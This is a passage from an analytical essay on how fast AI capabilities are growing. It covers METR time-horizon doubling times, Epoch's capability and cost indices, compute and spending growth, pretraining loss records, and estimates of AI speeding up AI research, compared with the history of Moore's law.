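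The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. METR (2026) warns in a note on limitations that the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent, because the curve has only two parameters. A model that improves only on its hardest tasks gets a flatter curve, so its 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on easy tasks.

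### How the doubling time shortened

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The new set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
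| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

In the first row, METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. It rounds 196 days up to seven months. METR's 95 percent interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, just below the 162 to 223 days it gave for the whole period on the old tasks. It gives no interval for the last row, which covers only about two years of models.

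The measured rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 were 35 and 57 percent shorter than on the old ones, while GPT-5's was 55 percent longer, which made the trend line steeper. Between the GPT-4 of March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones. METR describes the change in doubling time from 165 days to 131 as 20 percent more rapid progress. The doubling time fell by that percentage, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26 percent.

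On November 20, 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new doubling time is 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

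A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. This is slower than the 89 days in the table, so the update is evidence of continued fast growth but not of another acceleration. The two task sets differ too much for a closer comparison. The level also roughly fits the trend. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and at one doubling every 3.6 months, the best models would reach 40 hours about ten and a half months later.

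A forecast based on the older trend would have been much lower. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The 2019 to 2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 then came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and that METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours.

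### A scale without human timings

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. No single benchmark can cover many years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all. But each model is tested on several benchmarks, and each benchmark has results from several models, so a statistical model can place all the AI models and benchmarks on one scale.

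Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built for comparison with the ECI, which uses the same kind of model:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time. METR's curve is a special case in which a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it. Epoch instead estimates difficulty from models' right and wrong answers.

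The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch stretched the mathematics index so that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but this does not mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more able. A steady rise on such a scale means that the odds of solving a given question grow by the same factor every year. If ability rises by one unit a year before the stretching, and a is 1, a question that models answer correctly 10 percent of the time this year will have a success rate of 23 percent next year and 45 percent the year after.

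In April 2026, Epoch used both kinds of scale to test whether progress had accelerated. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and an index based on the WeirdML set of machine-learning problems. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. For each test, Epoch fitted the curves to data up to a cutoff date and checked how well they predicted the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the process.

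A single straight line fit worse than accelerating curves on three of the four measures. The best overall fit used two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and first appeared in 2024. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise current rate. The split between the two groups also coincides with several changes, because developers were giving models more computing time per answer and more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts.

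WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, which Epoch thinks may be unlike the conditions developers have been training for. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works best on such problems, and Epoch warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

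Evidence from inside Anthropic also suggests that progress has accelerated. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that progress there, measured on an in-house version of the ECI, was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, although Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

### Weak points in the time horizon

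METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks in its January 2026 set and estimated the rest. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, describes the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could solve almost everything in it. METR later labelled any horizon above 16 hours on the set unreliable. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the latest rate. Small choices in the analysis matter more under these conditions. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent horizons fell by up to 20 percent and early ones by less.

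Errors in the human timings do much less damage to the doubling time than to the horizons. Suppose that the true time for a task is

true time = c × (measured time)^k.

The constant c moves every horizon up or down by the same factor, so the line on a logarithmic chart shifts without changing its slope. Only k affects the growth rate, by multiplying the number of doublings. If k were 1.1, a doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 3.3 months.

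*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (November 29, 2026), found that METR's doubling time was much more robust than the horizons themselves. It allowed for tasks that few people had attempted or that no one had completed, and no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR suspects a bias in the opposite direction, because its testers lack the background knowledge of someone who does that work every day.

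ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, an error that would change k. Stronger people would have finished faster than an average professional, so the long tasks would look too short and the true growth would be faster than the published trend. The reanalysis also did not vary the tasks. Changing them had shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by 21 percent, so "robust" is right for the timings but too strong for the trend as a whole.

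Tenfold increases in human time also do not add equal difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both steps count as the same number of doublings.

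This could explain some of the speed-up, since the best models passed through that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025. It cannot explain all of it, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 was already at 60 minutes in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months, all beyond that easy range.

Even perfect timings would not settle the future shape of the curve. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable curves fit the January 2026 data equally well but give very different forecasts. METR prefers an exponential to an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, though clock frequencies showed no sign of slowing up to 2002 either. METR also notes that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

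### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check. Most jobs are not like that, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. It compares a two-hour horizon to what a new hire could do in two hours, which may be much less than an experienced colleague could do.

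OpenAI and Google have published figures from their own staff's work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares them with benchmark results, taking the OpenAI data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80 percent success, benchmark-based horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Using the best benchmark-based horizon for September 1, 26.7 hours, the ratios were 133 and 177, which imply internal 80 percent horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

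Some of the gap comes from the method. The 26.7 hours in Naam's comparison was converted from ECI scores, not measured directly. Critics also objected that real work includes tasks nobody could complete as given, and an 80 percent threshold is very sensitive to these. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. With β equal to 1 in METR's curve, that cuts the 80% horizon from a quarter of the 50% horizon to a sixteenth. This fourfold reduction is large, but it does not fully explain a 33-fold gap.

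The gap looks less extreme at a lower threshold. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If Naam's figure describes similar work, success falls only from 80 percent to 46 percent as tasks get about 15 times longer. The kind of task seems to matter more. The agents succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

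The more serious claim for the question of rates is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. A growing gap between the two would mean that benchmarks overstate the rate of progress on real work, whereas a constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged. The evidence so far covers only four months, which is little more than one doubling on the METR trend. Staff may also give the agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the internal figure down.

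METR tested judgment directly in its November update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, adds that models are improving on such tasks too. METR rated models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though that bar must be lower than actual usefulness. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because they can't be scored automatically.

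Epoch got a similar result when it gave real tasks from its staff to six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI scores. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can therefore have a high ECI score and still fail at an ordinary research job, and neither the index nor the time horizon gives a growth rate for the work on which models still fail.

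### The price of a given score

Price is easier to measure than ability, since companies publish what they charge. The usual method is to choose a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it over time. Epoch estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that this price fell about 13-fold a year. That is a halving every 3.2 months, or a drop of 92 percent a year, compared with 20 to 30 percent a year for cost per transistor when it was still falling.

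Estimates for particular tests vary widely. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of reaching 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. This 750-fold fall amounts to more than 80-fold a year, far above Epoch's general figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch study in which prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study by Erol and colleagues, in which the expected cost of getting one correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a mathematics test, but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024, a set of harder competition problems.

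Some of the spread probably comes from where each trend starts. The first model to reach a score is often large and expensive, so a trend that begins there starts from an unusually high price. Benchmark scores also overstate what a cheap model can do if its developer trained it on similar questions.

Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the fall. Epoch estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew about 1.5-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, which accounts for 0.6 of the 3.7 doublings a year. The remaining factor of almost nine each year must come mainly from smaller models that match the scores of older, larger ones and from software that runs models more efficiently.

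Customers and developers don't necessarily spend less as a result, because the 13-fold figure is for a fixed level of ability and most of the money goes toward new abilities. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

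### Computing power added and computing power in use

Epoch tracks AI computing power through chip sales. In October 2026 it estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. These figures measure additions to the total stock of computing power. Because the stock is the sum of all additions so far, its growth takes a few years to slow after the growth of additions does. The table shows this for an imaginary industry that sells one unit of computing power in 2022. Additions grow sixfold a year up to 2023 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, and no chip wears out.

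| Year | Added in the year | Growth | Total stock | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 6-fold | 1.2 | 6-fold |
| 2023 | 6 | 6-fold | 7.2 | 6-fold |
| 2024 | 15 | 2.5-fold | 22.2 | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 2.5-fold | 59.7 | 2.7-fold |
| 2026 | 93.8 | 2.5-fold | 153.5 | 2.6-fold |

Epoch estimates that the real stock also grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The stock has therefore almost finished adjusting to the 2024 slowdown, and will keep growing at about this rate unless additions change pace again.

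Growth in a single quarter can be very different. The total computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose about 65 percent, so the average chip was about 20 percent more powerful.

The growth rate also depends on what the chips are used for. Epoch found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that computing power grew 2.6-fold. Its capacity measure accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed, because a chip running an agent spends much of its time waiting for data. In newer chips, memory and links improved faster than arithmetic speed.

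Developers seldom disclose how much computing power they use to train a model, so figures for training are older and less certain. In 2024 Epoch estimated that the computing power used to train notable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and found that growth among the largest models had slowed around 2018. Spending figures are more recent. If the computing power a dollar buys rose 1.5-fold a year, Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending implies that its computing power grew about sixfold a year. That includes computing power for serving customers and running experiments as well as training. The world's stock is growing much more slowly, so Anthropic must be taking a rising share of it.

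| Measure | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, 2019 to 2025 | 3.6-fold | 1.9 |
| Time horizon, November 2026 update | 10-fold | 3.3 |
| Performance per dollar at a fixed score | 13-fold | 3.7 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, 2023 | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.3 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold to date | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
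| Capacity of those chips to run agents | 4.6-fold | 2.2 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold | 2.0 |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold | 1.6 |

Over the long run, time horizons grew by 1.9 doublings a year and training compute by a similar 2.0 to 2.3. If that relationship still held, tenfold growth in time horizons would need roughly tenfold growth in training compute. No input in the table is growing that fast, and even the sixfold estimate for Anthropic is only 2.6 doublings. Either something else, such as better training methods, now contributes more of the growth than it used to, or METR's scale exaggerates recent gains.

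## What the chip history implies for AI's rates

In 1975 Moore split past growth into the factors behind it and asked how much longer each could last. In AI, spending is the factor with the clearest limit. If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, the doubling time of AI's inputs would lengthen from about three months to about six. But the factors behind AI's growth depend on one another more than Moore's did, and AI models now seem to be speeding up the research that improves them.

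### Spending, hardware and algorithms

Cotra describes a model's "effective compute" as its training compute multiplied by what Anthropic calls compute multipliers, improvements in algorithms that get the same result from less computing. An algorithm that needs a third of the computing power has a multiplier of three. Training compute is the money spent multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys.

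The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, which is near the top of the long-run range for notable models, and algorithms improve threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and its doubling time is

12 / log₂ 15 = 3.1 months.

Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.4-fold a year in Nvidia's datacenter chips, so spending has to supply the other factor of 3.6.

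| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.6-fold | 1.84 | 47% |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.4-fold | 0.49 | 12% |
| Algorithms | 3-fold | 1.58 | 41% |
| Total | 15-fold | 3.91 | 100% |

If spending levels off, training compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, and effective compute grows 4.2-fold, doubling every 5.8 months. Moore's packing gains supplied 42 percent of the doublings in his data, a share similar to that of spending growth in AI, and losing them had a similar effect.

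Growth in computing spending has to slow eventually. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. Fourfold annual growth would take that to $2.6 trillion in three years and $10 trillion in four, far beyond any company's revenue today. When the slowdown comes depends mostly on how fast revenue grows. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the combined revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026.

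Part of that speed-up came from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. This effect can continue only until Anthropic makes up most of the total.

Computing power has a similar limit. Anthropic's appears to be growing about sixfold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.6-fold. At those rates, a company that started with a tenth of the world's AI computing power would have all of it in less than three years, so its growth would have to slow towards the industry's rate well before then.

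The chip history applies most directly to hardware, which contributes the least to the illustration's growth. Shorter number formats can add little more, and the energy per transistor switch now falls slowly. But even if computing power per dollar stopped improving, the illustration's growth would fall only from 15-fold to about 11-fold a year, a doubling every 3.5 months. Hardware would matter much more once spending levelled off, because it would then be the only source of growth in compute.

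Algorithms are the hardest to judge. Moore could estimate how much further packing could improve by comparing the best chip with a fully packed one, but nobody knows how little computing the best possible training algorithm would need. The current rate is uncertain too. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year. At that rate, if spending levelled off, the doubling time would lengthen from 2.1 months to 3.2, a much smaller slowdown than in the illustration.

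### Why the factors do not simply multiply

Moore's factors multiplied by definition. In AI, a change in one factor can change the others.

Davidson explains that this happens partly because many new algorithms save little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones. One example is mixture of experts, an architecture that activates only part of the model for each piece of text. Using invented numbers, Davidson supposes that it is 1.1 times as efficient as the older design in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Some of what looks like progress in algorithms therefore comes from growing compute, and would stop if compute stopped growing.

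He also shows how to measure the effect, again with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025, then another in 2026 with three times the compute and newer algorithms. The 2025 algorithms would have needed ten times the original compute to match the newer model, so the gain from algorithms appears to be 10/3, or about 3.3-fold. But if the company trains a model using the 2026 algorithms and only the 2025 amount of compute, the older algorithms need 2.5 times that amount to match it. Davidson expects the real bias to be small, because companies probably measure progress every few months and compute grows little in that time.

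Slower growth in compute would also slow the discovery of new algorithms, because researchers test them by running experiments. Better algorithms, in turn, make better products, which bring in revenue to spend on more compute. The table varies the illustration to show how much these links could matter.

| Assumption | Compute per year | Algorithms per year | Effective compute per year | Doubling time |
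|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rates continue | 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 3.1 months |
| Compute slows to the growth of the world's stock | 2.6-fold | 3-fold | 7.8-fold | 4.0 months |
| Spending levels off | 1.4-fold | 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
| Spending levels off and algorithms slow slightly | 1.4-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Spending levels off and algorithms double twice as often | 1.4-fold | 9-fold | 12.6-fold | 3.3 months |

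In the last row, faster research makes up for almost all of the lost spending growth. Whether that is realistic depends on how much AI speeds up research.

Effective compute also differs from ability. The closest measure of what a model gains from pretraining, its first and usually largest stage of training, is its loss, and a lower loss is better. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Developers give the model part of a text and look up the probability it assigned to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. They repeat this for every token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

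In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published previously private loss records. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists four OpenAI models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

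| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

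*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is probably not the whole cause, because o3 also uses more computation for each answer. Either way, a forecast of ability based only on pretraining would have missed most of the progress between the two models.

### Was reinforcement learning a temporary boost?

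The same comparison supports an argument that AI's recent speed could not last. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord observes that developers made little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scaled it up by another factor of ten, and OpenAI then quietly retired the model. Developers turned instead to large-scale reinforcement learning, which produced the gains in mathematics and programming.

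In an Alignment Forum comment, Popst suggests that this kind of acceleration may be temporary, because developers were scaling up methods that started from a very low base but are much more expensive to scale. Reinforcement learning is expensive partly because its feedback is sparse. In pretraining, the model learns from every token, but in reinforcement learning on a long task, it may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single result of success or failure.

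A low base allows fast growth for a while. Suppose a developer's total training compute grows fivefold a year, and reinforcement learning's share of it starts at 1 percent and quadruples every year. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 20-fold a year, and after three years it takes up 64 percent of the total. The share cannot quadruple again, so its compute can then grow little faster than the total, and soon no faster than fivefold a year.

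This factor can run out, and its ceiling is known because a share cannot exceed 100 percent. In that respect, the argument is stronger than a general expectation that progress will slow. Early in 2026, some forecasters concluded that the doubling time of METR's time horizon would return from three or four months to about seven, by the end of 2026 or during 2027.

The first acceleration fits the argument because it came too early for help from AI to explain it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent increase in the growth rate of its index to April 2024, and a 40 percent increase for METR's time horizon to October 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Popst adds that this was at least 18 months before AI coding tools were good enough to speed up researchers.

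The forecast for 2026 has been inaccurate. METR's November 2026 update put the doubling time at 3.6 months, well below seven months. There is also evidence that pretraining began to improve again just as the boost from reinforcement learning was expected to fade.

That evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss record since GPT-3.5. His chart uses another name for this loss, log-perplexity. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

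overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one.

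Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved rapidly starting with GPT-5.3. If so, Ord was right that pretraining had stalled, at least at OpenAI, but the stall ended.

The chart is not conclusive. Ord suspects its shape is a measurement artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, which can shift the loss without any change in the model. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of text. The steep part also covers less than a year.

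If the chart is right, something similar happened with chips in the 1990s, when line widths began to shrink faster just as growth in chip area was ending. The published figures do not separate out reinforcement learning's contribution, so the forecasters may have been right that its growth would slow. But for the total to slow as well, the other factors had to keep to their old rates. Moore made the same assumption about area and line width in 1975, and it held. In AI it failed within a year, although the part of the forecast about 2027 is still open.

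### AI's contribution to AI research

Some of the latest improvement may come from AI itself. From August to October 2026, a METR team worked at Anthropic with access to internal benchmark scores, records of training compute and about 15 staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or three times the earlier one.

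The published evidence is mainly AECI, which METR found had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

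When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Of the two, only the first would mean that the acceleration at Anthropic was partly an illusion. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later change look larger than it was.

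The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. That percentage is a judgment, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

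If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works this out in steps. Training compute did not speed up, so all the extra growth has to come from algorithms. If algorithms normally supply a share *a* of the doublings, they have to improve

1 + 1/a

times as fast to double the total. For a share of one half that is three times as fast, and for two-thirds it is 2.5 times. (The illustration above has a share of 41 percent, which gives about 3.5.)

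Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. If compute stays on its previous trend, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. She expects ideas to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, so she guesses it would take about ten times the labour. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

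The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and algorithms supply half the doublings, labour needs to increase only about threefold.

Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processor cores can speed up a program, gives a reason to doubt the tenfold figure. If AI speeds up only part of a researcher's work, the rest limits the overall speed-up. Kwa, a METR researcher writing for himself, points out that if coding is half the job and the other half is a strict bottleneck, no coding tool can more than double the output. By the same formula, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to accelerate at least 90 percent of the work. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on their own. They could still help people with nearly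 all of the work, but the tenfold figure seems more likely to be too high than too low.

### Will the feedback sustain itself?

Faster research could produce better AI, which would speed up research again. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that this loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but thinks each further step takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to keep up the pace.

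The disagreement is largely about a number Davidson calls r, which he estimates by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is 2, doubling the total research effort so far doubles efficiency twice.

Suppose AI does all the research, hardware is fixed, and the amount of AI labour is proportional to efficiency. Doubling efficiency once then takes 2^(1/r) times the accumulated research effort, but also doubles the labour available for the next round. Each doubling therefore takes

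2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 4.2 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 0.2 | 16 | 8 years | 128 years |

Progress speeds up without limit if r is above 1 and dies out if r is below 1. When r is above 1, the model must fail at some point because it reaches infinite efficiency in a finite time, which is less than two years if r is 2. On one reading of Naam's figure, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop alone would produce almost nothing after the first doubling. But progress would continue as long as companies kept adding chips.

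Naam published his argument in September 2026, before METR's assessment. METR's findings weaken his claim that there was no sign of acceleration. They do less to weaken his argument about diminishing returns, because a one-time increase in research labour would raise the pace even if r were well below 1, and the gain would then fade. Cotra agrees that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new rate, but expects it to do so.

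*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. If the pace at Anthropic keeps rising over the next year while training compute grows at its old rate, r is probably higher than Naam thinks. A pace that settles at about twice the old one would fit either view for some time.

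### Computers that helped design chips

Chips had a feedback loop as well, because engineers used computers to design the chips for the next computers. People could draw the 2,300 transistors of Intel's first processor by hand. The Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million, about 18,000 times as many. If each transistor had still taken the same amount of human work, Intel would have needed about 18,000 times as much labour. Programs that placed components, routed the wires and checked the result made such chips possible.

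Yet transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, even as the designers' own computers became thousands of times faster. Design software helped designers manage a growing workload. Cotra similarly expects AI to need ever more influence on research just to maintain its pace. The software also did little to speed up improvements in manufacturing. Each new process generation depended on lenses, materials, cleaner factories and equipment from many suppliers, and took two or three years to bring into production.

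The chip history is some evidence that a feedback loop can run for decades without causing runaway growth. It is weak evidence about AI, for two reasons. First, chip design programs did not propose new transistors or decide which experiments to run, whereas AI models already write research code and can suggest what to test. Second, an improved training algorithm needs no new factory, so a developer can use it in the next training run. AI research still has physical bottlenecks, mainly the chips for experiments, and these could eventually limit it as factories limited chip makers.

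### How much one technology can show

Moore's law is famous because it lasted, so it is not a typical case. CCD memories came from the same industry in the same decade, and experts forecast their future just as confidently, but the technology failed within a few years. A forecast for AI based on CCDs would be much gloomier than one based on Moore's law, and anyone who looks only at slowdowns in chips will conclude that technologies slow down.

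Chip progress also sped up at times. In the 1990s, new process generations began arriving every two years instead of every three, and clock frequency grew much faster than Intel had forecast. Both changes were hard to predict from the earlier trends.

Farmer and Lafond's sample of 53 technologies is better evidence than chips alone. Their model assumes that progress has no tendency to slow down, and its forecast errors were about as large as it predicted. Rates may still fall in some cases, but this result doesn't support a general rule that they do. A forecast of slower progress therefore needs a specific cause, such as the ceiling on spending.

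Whether a technology has slowed also depends on the measure. In 2005, clock frequency had stalled, but transistor counts were growing as before. At the end of 2025, someone judging AI by OpenAI's pretraining loss could have concluded that progress had nearly stopped for almost three years. But the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising faster than before, the WeirdML index was rising at the same pace, and sales of AI computing power were growing more slowly. The chip measures had fixed units, whereas the size of an acceleration in AI ability depends partly on how an index spaces its scores.

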